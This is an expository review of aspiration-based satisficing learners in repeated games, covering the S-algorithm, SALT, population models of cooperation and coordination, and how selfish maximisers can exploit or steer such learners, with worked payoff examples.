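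They then simulated 500 players, each of whom played 200 rounds against every other player in each generation. All players started with fixed aspirations between -1 and 0 and opened with defection. They carried out the wrong action about 2% of the time. After each generation, one of two randomly chosen players copied the other, usually the one with the higher payoff, and the copy changed slightly at random. These changes could also give players aspirations that adapt during play, which the next section discusses.

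With that ability available, the population's average starting aspiration did exceed 2, taking a mean of about 376,000 generations across five runs (standard deviation about 151,000). In the run described in detail, a win-stay, lose-shift player appeared after roughly 350,000 generations and its descendants soon took over. The average then drifted between 2 and 4, as expected, because aspirations in that range produce nearly the same behaviour.

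Five runs is a small sample, and one run with smaller random changes in aspiration hadn't reached 2 after two million generations. Frequent mistakes also undermine the result. When players took the wrong action 10% of the time, those with aspirations between 0 and 2 could invade a win-stay, lose-shift population.

### Sudden drops in larger populations

The satisficers above can respond separately to each partner. In another group of models, a player uses the same action against everyone and compares its average payoff with its aspiration. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) studies such a population, in which all players have the same fixed aspiration α. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = -0.5, and most of the simulations had 10,000 players.

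Cooperation in this model can collapse after a tiny increase in α. If x is the share of cooperators, then in a large population a cooperator gets 1.5x - 0.5 on average and a defector gets 1.5x. As long as α is below both payoffs, everyone is satisfied and x stays constant. When α rises just above the cooperators' payoff, cooperators begin to defect. This lowers the payoff of the remaining cooperators, so more of them defect. The decline stops only if defectors become dissatisfied too and start switching back.

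Aguilar-Janita and colleagues ran the model from three starting shares. The critical aspirations below come from the two payoff formulas.

| Cooperators at the start | Critical aspiration | Cooperators just above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | -0.35 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.85 | 50% |

Two populations with the same aspiration can therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation. With α = 0.5, a population that starts with 90% cooperators keeps them all, while one that starts with 50% falls to a third. Two individuals with that aspiration would play win-stay, lose-shift and settle into full cooperation. A player in the large population can't do this, because changing its action affects every partner at once, including those who cooperated.

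Once cooperation has collapsed, raising α further restores some of it, and Aguilar-Janita and colleagues conclude that higher aspirations generally promote cooperation. At α = 0.75 and above, however, cooperation returns to one half because everyone is dissatisfied and keeps switching, so it would be misleading to call the society cooperative.

*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* points out that real players make mistakes and don't apply a threshold so strictly. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues therefore also let players switch with a probability that depends on how far their payoff is from α, at noise levels of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.02, the population at first behaves much as it does without noise, for a period they consider comparable to a typical social experiment. Cooperation later falls to a lower level that doesn't depend on where the population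 started. An experiment that ends before this fall could overestimate long-run cooperation.

This helps to reconcile their results with those of Lim and Wittek (2018), who found in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* that the ordinary rule never brings cooperators above half the population. Lim and Wittek's players always have some chance of switching, so an initial cooperative majority eventually disappears.

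Lim and Wittek proposed a different rule in which players defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied. They reasoned that a satisfied cooperator can avoid the cost of cooperating and still expect to be satisfied. Under this rule, cooperators outnumber defectors if the aspiration α is above (1 - c)/2, where c is again the cost of cooperating and the benefit to the partner is 1. With c = 0.1 the threshold is 0.45. The condition also held in simulations where players followed the rule almost without error.

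A maximiser would exploit this rule in the two-player game by always defecting. With any aspiration above 0, a satisficer that opens with cooperation gets 0 against a defector, is dissatisfied, and cooperates again, so the maximiser collects 5 in every round. The rule increases cooperation among players who all follow it, but it removes the threat that keeps a selfish partner cooperating.

A player's position in a network also matters. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, players interact only with their neighbours, and a dissatisfied player tries to copy a neighbour's action instead of automatically switching. Intermediate aspirations led to almost complete cooperation, even when defection was very tempting. *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with voluntary participation* adds the option of staying out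 of the game. Aspirations up to 0.5 mostly kept players from changing their actions, and aspirations between 0.5 and 0.75 could produce nearly full cooperation. Above 0.75, cooperation, defection and staying out each became the most successful choice in turn.

*Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simulated firms that can stop sharing resources and return later. An intermediate range of aspirations kept the most firms active and cooperating, though the range shifted somewhat with how much weight firms gave to payoffs in their decisions. The boundaries in these network models depend on the payoffs and the copying rule, so they don't carry over to the two-player game, where the limits are P and R.

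## Satisficers that learn, against selfish opponents

A fixed aspiration between P and R protects cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player can choose one only if it knows the payoffs. A player that doesn't know them can instead adjust its aspiration as it plays, raising it after good payoffs and lowering it after poor ones. The same player may then come to expect 4 from a partner that cooperates and settle for 2 from one that never does. But an opponent's actions affect those payoffs, so a selfish opponent may be able to steer the aspiration.

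### Two learners facing each other

In *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two satisficers who repeatedly play the same two-action game. A player repeats its action if satisfied, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on how far its payoff fell below its aspiration. Aspirations follow past payoffs, with occasional random shocks up or down.

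In *Aspirations and Behavioral*, Ray, one of the theorem's four authors, summarises it as showing that both players must eventually cooperate most of the time if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough. The theorem holds for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for some games in which the players' interests conflict less. Neither player has to know the other's payoffs or see the other's actions.

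Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, analyse a version for any number of players and actions. They say that their work "develops (and corrects)" an earlier two-player model, apparently this one. In their version, a dissatisfied player repeats its action with probability

max(h, 1 - c × shortfall),

where c is positive and h is a minimum between 0 and 1. With c = 0.2 and h = 0.1, a player that wanted 4 and got 2 repeats its action 60% of the time, and one that got 0 repeats it 20% of the time.

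Chasparis and colleagues prove that without shocks the players eventually settle permanently on one combination of actions, and each player's aspiration approaches their payoff from it. If shocks are very rare, the players spend nearly all their time at such resting points. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four: both players cooperate with aspirations of 4, both defect with aspirations of 2, or either player defects while the other cooperates, with aspirations of 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

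The theorem depends on what a single shock does at each resting point. The following sketch uses the standard payoffs to illustrate this and is not the published proof. Suppose A and B are both defecting.

1. A shock raises A's aspiration from 2 to 2.3. A is no longer satisfied with 2 and tries cooperating.
2. A gets 0 and B gets 5, which pulls B's aspiration slightly above 2.
3. A returns to defection. Both get 2, and both are now dissatisfied.
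4. If they happen to switch in the same round, both get 4 and stay there.

Suppose both players are cooperating and a shock raises A's aspiration from 4 to 4.3. A defects, B gets 0 and soon defects too, and both are dissatisfied with their new payoff of 2. While both aspirations are between 2 and 4, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. They have many rounds to return to it if aspirations adjust slowly, but fast-adjusting aspirations may fall to 2 first, and the players then settle for mutual defection.

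The exploitative resting points don't last either. Once a shock raises the exploited player's aspiration above 0, that player defects and gets at least 2, so it has no reason to go back to cooperating.

Suppose a shock moves the pair from defection to cooperation one time in five, and from cooperation to defection one time in 500. In the long run they cooperate 99% of the time (0.2/(0.2 + 0.002)). But if shocks come once in 10,000 rounds, a pair that starts with mutual defection will take 50,000 rounds on average to begin cooperating.

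The shocks are needed because mutual defection is stable without them. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) found that, in a related model, learning can settle on efficient outcomes, but also on any "protected" Nash equilibrium, in which neither player suffers if the other changes its action. Mutual defection is protected, since a player that defects gets 5 instead of 2 if the other starts to cooperate. The outcome then depends on the players' starting aspirations.

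The result also depends on the same two players playing each other throughout. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996) studied a similar rule in a population. They found that if dissatisfied players are responsive enough, some players keep cooperating, but always fewer than half the population.

### The S-algorithm

The theorem does not cover an opponent that follows some other rule. To study such opponents, computer scientists have mostly used a simpler learner without shocks. Crandall and Goodrich (2008) call it the S-algorithm in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*.

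1. Choose a starting aspiration α.
2. If the last payoff was at least α, repeat the last action. Otherwise pick any action at random, including possibly the last one.
3. Observe the new payoff and set the new aspiration to λ × old aspiration + (1 - λ) × payoff.
4. Go back to step 2.

The number λ is between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 make learning slower. The aspiration is an average of past payoffs, weighted toward recent ones.

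Here is one possible run against an opponent that always defects, with λ = 0.8 and a starting aspiration of 4.

| Round | Aspiration | Action | Payoff | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | cooperate | 0 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 3.20 | defect | 2 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 2.96 | defect | 2 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 2.77 | cooperate | 0 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 2.21 | cooperate | 0 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 1.77 | defect | 2 | 1.82 |
| 7 | 1.82 | defect | 2 | 1.85 |

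For the first five rounds neither action is good enough, so the learner chooses at random. In round 6, defection satisfies it. The learner then defects forever, and its aspiration climbs back towards 2. Cooperation can never satisfy it against this opponent, because its aspiration is an average that starts at 4 and adds only payoffs of 0 and 2, so it stays above 0.

The learner averages 1 per round while it is dissatisfied, as win-stay, lose-shift does against a constant defector. Once it has settled, it gets 2 in every round.

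Slow learning prolongs the period of low payoffs. The aspiration takes about five rounds to fall from 4 to 2 with λ = 0.8, and about 109 with λ = 0.99. But fast learning makes cooperation between two learners fragile. With λ = 0.5, a single payoff of 0 cuts a player's aspiration from 4 to 2, and the player can then settle for mutual defection.

### What a selfish opponent can gain

A maximiser that knows the learner's rule has good reason to cooperate in this game. Suppose the learner is cooperating and its aspiration is between 2 and 4. If the maximiser cooperates too, it gets 4 each round. If it always defects, the learner starts choosing at random, and the maximiser averages 3.5 until the learner's aspiration falls far enough for mutual defection to satisfy it. After that the maximiser gets 2 each round. Even a maximiser that could foresee the learner's every move couldn't average more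 than 4, because each defection that earns 5 leads on average to one round of mutual defection at 2.

If the learner isn't cooperating yet, the maximiser can teach it to. The maximiser cooperates once. If the learner also cooperates in that round, both get 4 and keep cooperating. If the learner defects, it gets 5 and will defect again, so the maximiser defects in the next round to make the learner dissatisfied, then tries cooperating again.

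A partner that cooperates unconditionally does much worse. A learner that starts with an aspiration between 4 and 5 is dissatisfied with mutual cooperation, so it tries defection, gets 5 and keeps defecting. Its partner gets 0, even though the learner doesn't aim to exploit anyone.

### A dilemma with more players and choices

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, tested the algorithm in a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of N players has M units to divide between a private goal and a group goal. A player's payoff is

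(average contribution - k × own contribution) / (M(1 - k)),

where k is between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything, and 0 if nobody contributes. Whatever the others do, a player gains by contributing less. With two players, ten units and k = 0.6, a player who contributes nothing while the other contributes everything gets 1.25, and the other gets -0.25.

Stimpson and Goodrich illustrate the learning process with two players who start with aspirations of 1.5 and 2 and have λ = 0.99. No outcome satisfies either of them at first, so they try contributions at random while their aspirations fall. An outcome that exploits one player may soon satisfy the other, but the exploited player is then dissatisfied and keeps changing its contribution. The first outcome to satisfy both is usually full contribution by both, and they stay with it.

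In batches of 500 simulated games, two such learners earned close to the efficient payoff of 1. Their average declined gradually as the number of units rose to 20, mainly because they settled just short of full cooperation. Adding players lowered the average more, and with ten players and a moderate number of units it approached 0.5, the payoff from contributing at random.

Learners that try to maximise did worse in the same game. Q-learning estimates from experience how much reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Crandall and Goodrich report that Q-learners cooperated 40% of the time in groups of two, 35% in groups of three and 20% in groups of ten.

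Stimpson and Goodrich also considered players who predict the others' contributions and favour the actions with the highest predicted payoffs. A group of such players earns less the more strongly its members favour those actions. In groups of five, with three units each, players earn 0.5 on average if they ignore their predictions and choose at random, but only 0.012 if they nearly always choose the action with the highest predicted payoff.

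### Settling for too little

Against players who contribute nothing, a satisficer can't do better than contribute nothing too, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. It may still settle for a slightly worse action. Once its aspiration drops below 0, contributing nothing is at first the only action that is good enough. But if the satisficer doesn't happen to try it soon, its aspiration may fall so far that contributing one unit is good enough as well.

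Stimpson and Goodrich prove that this window lasts at least

W = log(1 - 1/M)/log λ - 1

rounds. The satisficer picks each of its M + 1 actions with equal probability during the window, so it finds the right one with a probability of at least

1 - (M/(M + 1))^W.

For M = 10, the formulas give these figures.

| λ | Minimum window in rounds | Minimum probability of contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
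| 0.95 | about 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | about 9 | 60% |
| 0.999 | about 104 | over 99.99% |

These are lower limits, and missing the best action may lower the payoff only slightly. In the two-player example, contributing one unit to a partner who contributes nothing gives -0.025, a tenth of the loss from contributing all ten. With only two actions the window never closes, which is why the learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma always ended up defecting.

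Stimpson and Goodrich concluded that even clever opponents would find it hard to exploit the satisficer, because it lowers its aspiration and defects when they act against it. They acknowledged that a coalition of clever agents might manipulate it. Crandall and Goodrich later showed that a single opponent can do so in some games.

### Security and efficiency

Crandall and Goodrich ask two things of a learning rule that sees only its own actions and payoffs.

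A rule is secure if, with high probability, its long-run average payoff is at most a small amount ε below its security level, whatever the other players do. The security level here is the most that a player can guarantee itself by always playing one action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 2, because a player who defects always gets at least 2.

A rule is efficient if players who all use it learn, with high probability, to play a nearly Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome of the game would raise every player's payoff by more than ε.

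Security and efficiency conflict because the player doesn't know whom it is facing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting forever is secure but rules out the efficient outcome, mutual cooperation. Cooperating forever allows that outcome but lets a selfish opponent exploit the player.

The S-algorithm isn't secure in every game. In the following example, the row player uses it and the column player gains whatever the row player loses. The cells show the row player's payoff.

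| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | -9 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

The row player can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by always playing B. But an opponent that can see the row player's aspiration and next action can hold it below 2 with a strategy Crandall and Goodrich call pumping. The opponent first gives the row player high payoffs to raise its aspiration, then gives it payoffs below that aspiration so that it tries the risky action A.

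Suppose λ = 0.9 and the row player, dissatisfied with an aspiration of 2.04, tries A. The opponent plays b, and the row player gets -9. Its aspiration drops to about 0.94. If it then chooses B, the opponent plays a for seven rounds. The row player gets 3 each time, and its aspiration climbs to 2.01. The opponent then plays b, and the row player gets 2, which equals its security level but is slightly below its aspiration, so it may try A again. Over these nine rounds it averages (-9 + 7 × 3 + 2)/9, or about 1.56.

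Pumping works because the aspiration weights recent payoffs more heavily than older ones, so a run of good rounds raises the aspiration above what the row player can sustain. As λ approaches 1, the aspiration follows the long-run average more closely, and in this game the row player's average payoff approaches 2.

Slow learning doesn't help in every game. Crandall and Goodrich add a third action that yields 1.8 or 1, depending on the opponent's choice. If pumping lowers the aspiration to 1.8 while the row player is trying this action, the opponent can give the row player 1.8 in every later round. The row player will then be satisfied forever with less than the 2 it could have guaranteed itself.

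An opponent can exploit the S-algorithm without seeing its aspiration. In simulations of the three-action game, WoLF-PHC did so when λ was 0.99. WoLF-PHC is a learner that gradually shifts towards actions with higher payoffs, and adapts faster when it is losing. When λ was 0.999, the S-algorithm averaged more than its security level, though Crandall and Goodrich suspect that WoLF-PHC could have exploited it with other settings.

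### Resetting the aspiration

Crandall and Goodrich's remedy is SALT (S-algorithm with Learned Trembles), where a tremble is a deliberate reset of the aspiration. SALT first plays at random to estimate its security level, the action that guarantees that level, and its highest payoff. It then sets its aspiration just above that highest payoff and follows the S-algorithm with three additions.

- From time to time, it resets its aspiration either to about its security level or to a value between roughly its current aspiration and its highest payoff.
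- After a reset to its security level or below, it plays the safe action until the next reset and ignores everything else.
- It records the average payoff that followed each reset, and increasingly chooses values that have paid well.

SALT chooses a reset value γ with probability proportional to exp(U(γ)/temperature), where U(γ) is the estimated payoff after a reset to γ. The temperature starts high, so that SALT tries many values, and falls over time until SALT nearly always picks the value with the highest estimated payoff. Resets also become rarer, but they never stop.

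Crandall and Goodrich prove that SALT is secure against any opponent in any repeated game with a finite table of payoffs. After a safe reset, SALT always earns at least its security level. If an opponent exploits SALT after other resets, the average payoff recorded for those resets falls below that level. SALT keeps resetting and increasingly chooses the resets with the highest average payoffs, so it eventually chooses the safe reset whenever the others lead to exploitation.

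This defeats pumping because good and bad rounds count towards the same record. In the example above, an aspiration that leads to an average of 1.56 looks worse than the safe reset, which yields at least 2. The opponent can keep SALT away from the safe action only by letting it average more than 2, and then SALT isn't being exploited.

The guarantee covers only the long run, so an opponent can still profit while SALT is learning. It is also weak in games where a player must choose at random to protect itself. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Either action could lose every time, so the security level as defined here is -1, which is already the worst possible result. A player that chooses at random can guarantee itself an average of 0.

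Resets can also repair an inefficient start. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's test games, a very high aspiration does harm.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| **B** | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

The best outcome for the pair is B and b, which gives the row player 100 and the column player 75. If two S-algorithm players both start with an aspiration of 100, the row player's aspiration falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. From then on, A satisfies the row player whatever the column player does. The column player can then get no more than 50, so it loses 25 by holding out for too much. With SALT, the column player learned to reset its aspiration to about 75 and the row player to about 100, and they settled on the best outcome.

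Crandall and Goodrich report that every two-player game has some combination of aspirations from which S-algorithm players can reach an efficient outcome. Some larger games have no such combination, including 2.62% of randomly generated games with three players, two actions each and only two possible payoffs.

### Against learners that maximise

Many learning rules are designed to find the best response to the other players' current behaviour, or to avoid regret. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. For example, two players who cooperate for 100 rounds get 400 each. If one had defected in every round while the other kept cooperating, it would have earned 500, so its regret is 100.

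A rule that drives regret to zero therefore can't keep cooperating, even though defecting would in practice have changed the other player's behaviour. Exp3, a no-regret rule that needs only its own payoffs, learned the selfish equilibrium in Stimpson and Goodrich's dilemma, as did WoLF-PHC.

Crandall and Goodrich tested SALT against Q-learning, WoLF-PHC, Exp3 and the plain S-algorithm in 50 randomly generated two-player games with five actions each. Each game lasted 200,000 rounds, and they compared average payoffs over the last 10,000.

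SALT earned more than each of its opponents. It earned more against Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and the S-algorithm than each of them earned against a copy of itself. It earned slightly less against Exp3 than Exp3 earned against a copy of itself. A selfish designer whose agent will meet Q-learners should therefore prefer SALT to another Q-learner, at least on average over games like these. Crandall and Goodrich designed SALT and chose the settings for its rivals, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

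SALT has no advantage in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In 50 random games of this kind, it lost slightly on average to WoLF-PHC and Exp3, which can learn to randomise, but it exploited Q-learning. Crandall and Goodrich recommend other rules when a player knows that the game is purely competitive.

The S-algorithm also can't learn to take turns. In one test game, at most one player can win 100 in each round, so no outcome satisfies both for long. Two S-algorithm players kept choosing at random and averaged about 33 each. Taking turns would have given them an average of 50 each. Q-learning and Exp3 achieved this by exploiting each other for long alternating periods.

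The S-algorithm learns quickly. In 50 random games against a copy of itself, it settled within about 100 rounds every time, while Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3 had not settled after 15,000. SALT took longer than the S-algorithm because it spends time on resets.

SALT's payoffs also dropped sharply in Stimpson and Goodrich's three-action dilemma as the number of players rose from three to nine. Much higher temperatures, which make SALT try different aspirations for longer, reduced the drop. Adding players caused no such drop in random games, probably because few of those games set individual gain so directly against the group's interests.

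### Noisy payoffs

Each of these learners always receives the same payoff from a given combination of the players' actions. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) points out that payoff measurements are noisy in many engineering applications, and that research on learning with aspirations has almost entirely ignored this.

Even a little noise can disrupt the S-algorithm. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of either 3.5 or 4.5, with equal and independent chances. Once both aspirations are near 4, each player is dissatisfied about half the time, and both are satisfied in only about a quarter of rounds. The noise alone will soon make them stop cooperating.

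The 2025 paper mentions one exception, a method with synchronised exploration phases in which each player repeats one action throughout. A player can then judge an action by its average payoff. Over 100 rounds, the average from mutual cooperation would typically be within about 0.05 of 4. A player that tolerated a shortfall of 0.2 would almost never give up cooperation by mistake.

However, a selfish opponent could vary its actions to exploit both the averaging and the tolerance. If it defected in two rounds out of every 100, the learner's average would fall by only 0.08, and the learner would usually keep cooperating. The learner's aspiration would then fall slightly, so the opponent could defect a little more often in later phases. The basic rule would not stop this decline at the security level of 2. To stop it there, the learner would need a safe action, as SALT has, and would have to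 switch to it when its average fell below 2.

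## Satisficers and maximisers in coordination games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player always earns more in the current round by defecting. In a coordination game, players do best by choosing the same action, so a maximiser gains nothing by exploiting a satisficer that already plays the better action. However, both may settle on the worse matching pair, which neither has a reason to leave.

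### One satisficer and one best responder

*When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate* (Roy 2000, published in a journal in 2007) studies a satisficer and a maximiser who play such a game forever. One of its examples has these payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **L** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players like H,H best, but H is risky because it yields nothing against L. If the other player chooses H with probability q, H gives 4q on average and L gives 3q + (1 - q), so H is the better choice only when q is above 1/2.

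The satisficer updates its aspiration as in the S-algorithm, to λ × old aspiration + (1 - λ) × payoff. It repeats an action if the payoff meets its aspiration, and is more likely to switch the further the payoff falls short. The maximiser knows these rules and uses them to calculate how likely the satisficer is to play H. It then chooses the action with the higher expected payoff in the current round, ignoring later rounds.

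Roy proves that, if neither player makes mistakes, the pair always settles permanently on either H,H or L,L. A high starting aspiration makes H,H more likely.

### How a mistake can help

Now suppose the maximiser occasionally plays the wrong action. Roy does not specify the satisficer's exact switching probabilities, so we use a simple rule: after a payoff x below its aspiration, the satisficer repeats its action with probability 1/(1 + x). Let λ be 0.2, which means fast adjustment, and suppose the pair is stuck at L,L and the satisficer's aspiration is 1.

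1. The maximiser plays H by mistake. The satisficer gets 3, and its aspiration jumps to 2.6.
2. The satisficer is content and plays L again. The maximiser foresees this and plays L too. Both get 1, which is 1.6 less than the satisficer now wants.
3. The satisficer switches to H with a probability of 62%. Since this is more than half, the maximiser also plays H. If the satisficer does switch, both get 4 and stay there. If it doesn't, it gets another 3, its aspiration rises again, and the pair returns to step 2.

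A single mistake is therefore certain to lead to H,H eventually. With λ = 0.75, the same mistake raises the aspiration only to 1.5. The satisficer then switches with probability one third, which is too low for the maximiser to risk H, and the pair usually returns to L,L.

The mistake raises the aspiration by (1 - λ) × (3 - 1), which must be enough to make the satisficer more likely than not to switch. Here the rise must exceed 1, so λ must be below 1/2. In Roy's other example, each player gets 10 for H,H and the game is otherwise the same. The maximiser then plays H if the chance of the satisficer playing H is above one in eight, and the aspiration rises enough for any λ below about 0.93.

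Two learning satisficers need slow adjustment instead, because a mismatch that raises one player's aspiration lowers the other's.

### How often the pair coordinates

Roy concludes that with fast enough adjustment and very rare mistakes, the pair plays H,H nearly all the time. However, the proof in the 2000 version shows only that a mistake at L,L is more likely to lead to H,H than a mistake at H,H is to lead to L,L. This guarantees only that the pair plays H,H more than half the time.

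In the example with λ = 0.2, if the maximiser plays L by mistake at H,H, the satisficer gets 0 instead of 4. The satisficer then switches to L with 80% probability, and its aspiration falls to 0.8. The maximiser expects the switch and also plays L, and both stay there because the satisficer's payoff of 1 now exceeds its aspiration. So 80% of mistakes at H,H lead to lasting L,L, while every mistake at L,L leads to H,H. In the long run, the pair spends 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%, of its time at H,H.

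Roy's conclusion holds in the game that pays 10. After the same mistake, the aspiration falls only to 2, so L,L still pays less than the aspiration and the pair always recovers.

If only the satisficer makes mistakes, by setting its aspiration too high or too low, the speed of adjustment doesn't matter. An accidental rise in the aspiration can move the pair out of L,L, but nothing can move it out of H,H, because Roy caps the aspiration at the payoff from H,H. He conjectures that speed would matter again without this cap.

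A patient maximiser can play H against L on purpose, rather than wait for an accident, to raise the satisficer's aspiration and then give it a payoff below that aspiration. With λ = 0.2 in the first game, the maximiser loses about 1.6 points on average before the pair reaches H,H, and gains 3 points in every round after that. With λ = 0.75, it would have to play H three times in a row before the satisficer became more likely than not to switch. The satisficer also gains from this manipulation, unlike the victims of pumping.

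### When players can change rules

Roy's players never change their rules. Dziubiński and Roy (2007), in *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games*, ask which rule survives when players can switch. Members of a large population meet in random pairs. Everyone can see which rule has been earning more on average, and some players who follow the other rule switch to it.

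In a simple coordination game, two players get 3 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and 0 if their choices differ. All satisficers have the same fixed aspiration. Maximisers have to find out what the rest of the population is doing, which lowers their payoff slightly, here by 0.1 a round.

Let s be the share of the population that satisfices and h the share of satisficers who play H. If all maximisers play H, each meets an H player with probability 1 - s(1 - h). If they all play L, each meets an L player with probability 1 - sh. Dziubiński and Roy assume that maximisers all choose H when

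3(1 - s(1 - h)) ≥ 1 - sh,

and otherwise all choose L. In some states this is a generous assumption, because the best action for one maximiser depends on what the other maximisers do, and the model has them all settle on the better option. They need no such help when sh is at least 1/4, since H is then best even if every other maximiser plays L.

Suppose half the population satisfices and 60% of the satisficers play H. Then satisficers playing H make up 30% of the population (sh = 0.3), so all the maximisers play H too, which brings the total playing H to 80%.

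- A satisficer who plays H gets 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 on average, and one who plays L gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The average for all satisficers is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.52.
- A maximiser gets 3 × 0.8 - 0.1 = 2.3.

Maximising looks far better at this point, and satisficers start switching to it. But the remaining satisficers are also moving to H. Once everyone plays H, satisficers earn 3 and maximisers earn 2.9, because maximisers still lose 0.1 learning something that no longer affects their choice.

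### Which rule survives

The outcome depends on the satisficer's aspiration and the starting point. A high aspiration is above 1 and at most 3, so only H,H satisfies it. A low aspiration is above 0 and at most 1, so L,L satisfies it too.

| Aspiration | More than a quarter of satisficers play H at the start | Maximisers play L and never change |
|---|---|---|
| High | only satisficers remain, and all play H | both rules can survive |
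| Low | only satisficers remain, and more than a quarter play H | only satisficers remain, and fewer than a quarter play H |

Dziubiński and Roy say in their introduction that a low aspiration always drives out the maximisers. Their theorems don't fully prove this, because they don't rule out endless cycles around the point where maximisers switch between H and L.

Satisficers and maximisers coexist only if the high aspiration is just a little above 1 and the cost is suitable. In the simulations, the rate at which satisficers switch rises with the square of their disappointment. With that switching rate, an aspiration of 1.1 and a cost of 0.05, the model's equations give a stable state in which about 89% of the population satisfices. About 6.5% of the satisficers play H, while everyone else plays L. Satisficers and maximisers both earn about 0.89.

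The satisficers in this state are slightly dissatisfied with a payoff of 1, so a few are always trying H. They nearly always get 0 and soon switch back. On average, these failed experiments lower satisficers' payoffs by as much as acquiring information lowers maximisers' payoffs, so neither group has a reason to switch to the other type.

Yet the satisficers would reach H,H if the maximisers weren't there. When a satisficer playing H meets one playing L, both get 0 and are equally likely to switch, so these encounters don't change the share playing H. Encounters between two L players slowly increase it. A maximiser, however, keeps playing L after a mismatch, so only the satisficer switches. A small group of maximisers, by responding correctly to the current population, keeps everyone's payoff at 0.89 when it could be about 3.

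### How much depends on the cost

If information were free, maximisers could never earn less than satisficers, and their rule would never die out. Any positive cost eventually removes them from a population heading for H,H, but if the cost is small, they fall behind only late in the process. With a cost of 0.1, maximisers stay ahead until only about 3.4% of satisficers still play L. With a cost of 0.01, they stay ahead until only about 0.3% do, and then trail by at most 0.01 a round.

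The size of the cost of being rational matters more in the other cases. If it doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 in the coexistence example, satisficers earn more whenever the maximisers play L. The maximisers then disappear and the remaining satisficers move to H, so the higher cost leaves everyone better off.

With a low aspiration, a higher cost of maximising hinders the spread of H. Maximisers who play H draw satisficers towards H, because satisficers who play L against them get 0 and switch. The share playing H stops changing once the maximisers have died out, which happens sooner when the cost is higher. If the cost is 0.1 and more than 28.5% of satisficers play H at the start, at least 96.5% do at the end. If the cost is 0.5, the starting share has to exceed 50%, and the theorem then guarantees a final share of only 75%.

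In the model, satisficers also learn which rule is earning more without giving up any payoff, and they start with an aspiration set for them at a useful level. An aspiration of 3.1 would leave them permanently dissatisfied, and Dziubiński and Roy exclude it by assumption.

They also point out that the argument doesn't carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is best there whatever others do, so a maximiser has nothing to find out and gives up no payoff for information. Even an artificial penalty of 0.1 a round wouldn't protect cooperating satisficers, since a maximiser among them would earn 5 - 0.1 = 4.9 a round while they earned about 4.

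### Strangers and lasting partners

Satisficers can sustain some cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if there are no maximisers, though how much depends on whether they keep the same partners. In the model by Vega Redondo and Palomino, everyone meets a new partner each round, and all players share one aspiration, which follows a population statistic such as the average payoff. Cooperators always remain a minority in this model.

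Full cooperation can't last among strangers. If nearly everyone cooperates and the aspiration is close to 4, a defector gets 5 from almost every partner and has no reason to stop. Each partner gets 0 and may start defecting in response, but it will be defecting against someone other than the original defector.

Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, keeps the pairs together and gets a very different result. His economy has many two-firm markets. A firm that earns at least the economy's average profit carries on as before, and one that earns less tries something else. Dixon justifies this rule by the pressure of capital markets, since owners replace managers or sell to a bidder when profits stay below normal.

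He proves that if some markets collude at some point, every market ends up colluding, meaning that it reaches the outcome with the highest joint profit. The result depends on three conditions.

- The two firms can reach the highest joint profit with equal shares.
- In the long run, aspirations are no lower than average profit and no higher than the profit from collusion.
- A firm that experiments has at least some small chance of trying each available action.

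With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, two cooperating firms get 4 each. The average payoff can't exceed 4, so they never change strategy. Once one market cooperates, the average is above 2, and firms in markets where both defect begin to experiment. If they choose at random, such a market takes eight rounds on average to reach cooperation. Exploitation doesn't last either, since the exploited firm soon defects too.

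Dixon also simulated firms that choose how much to produce, with a price of 1 minus total output and no costs. Colluding firms each produce 0.25 and earn 0.125. In the Nash equilibrium, they each produce a third and earn 0.111. Early on, more markets were at the equilibrium than at collusion, because 0.111 was still above the average profit. When the average passed 0.111, all the firms at the equilibrium began to experiment at once, and profits dropped sharply. The colluding markets did not change throughout, and the average eventually rose to 0.125.

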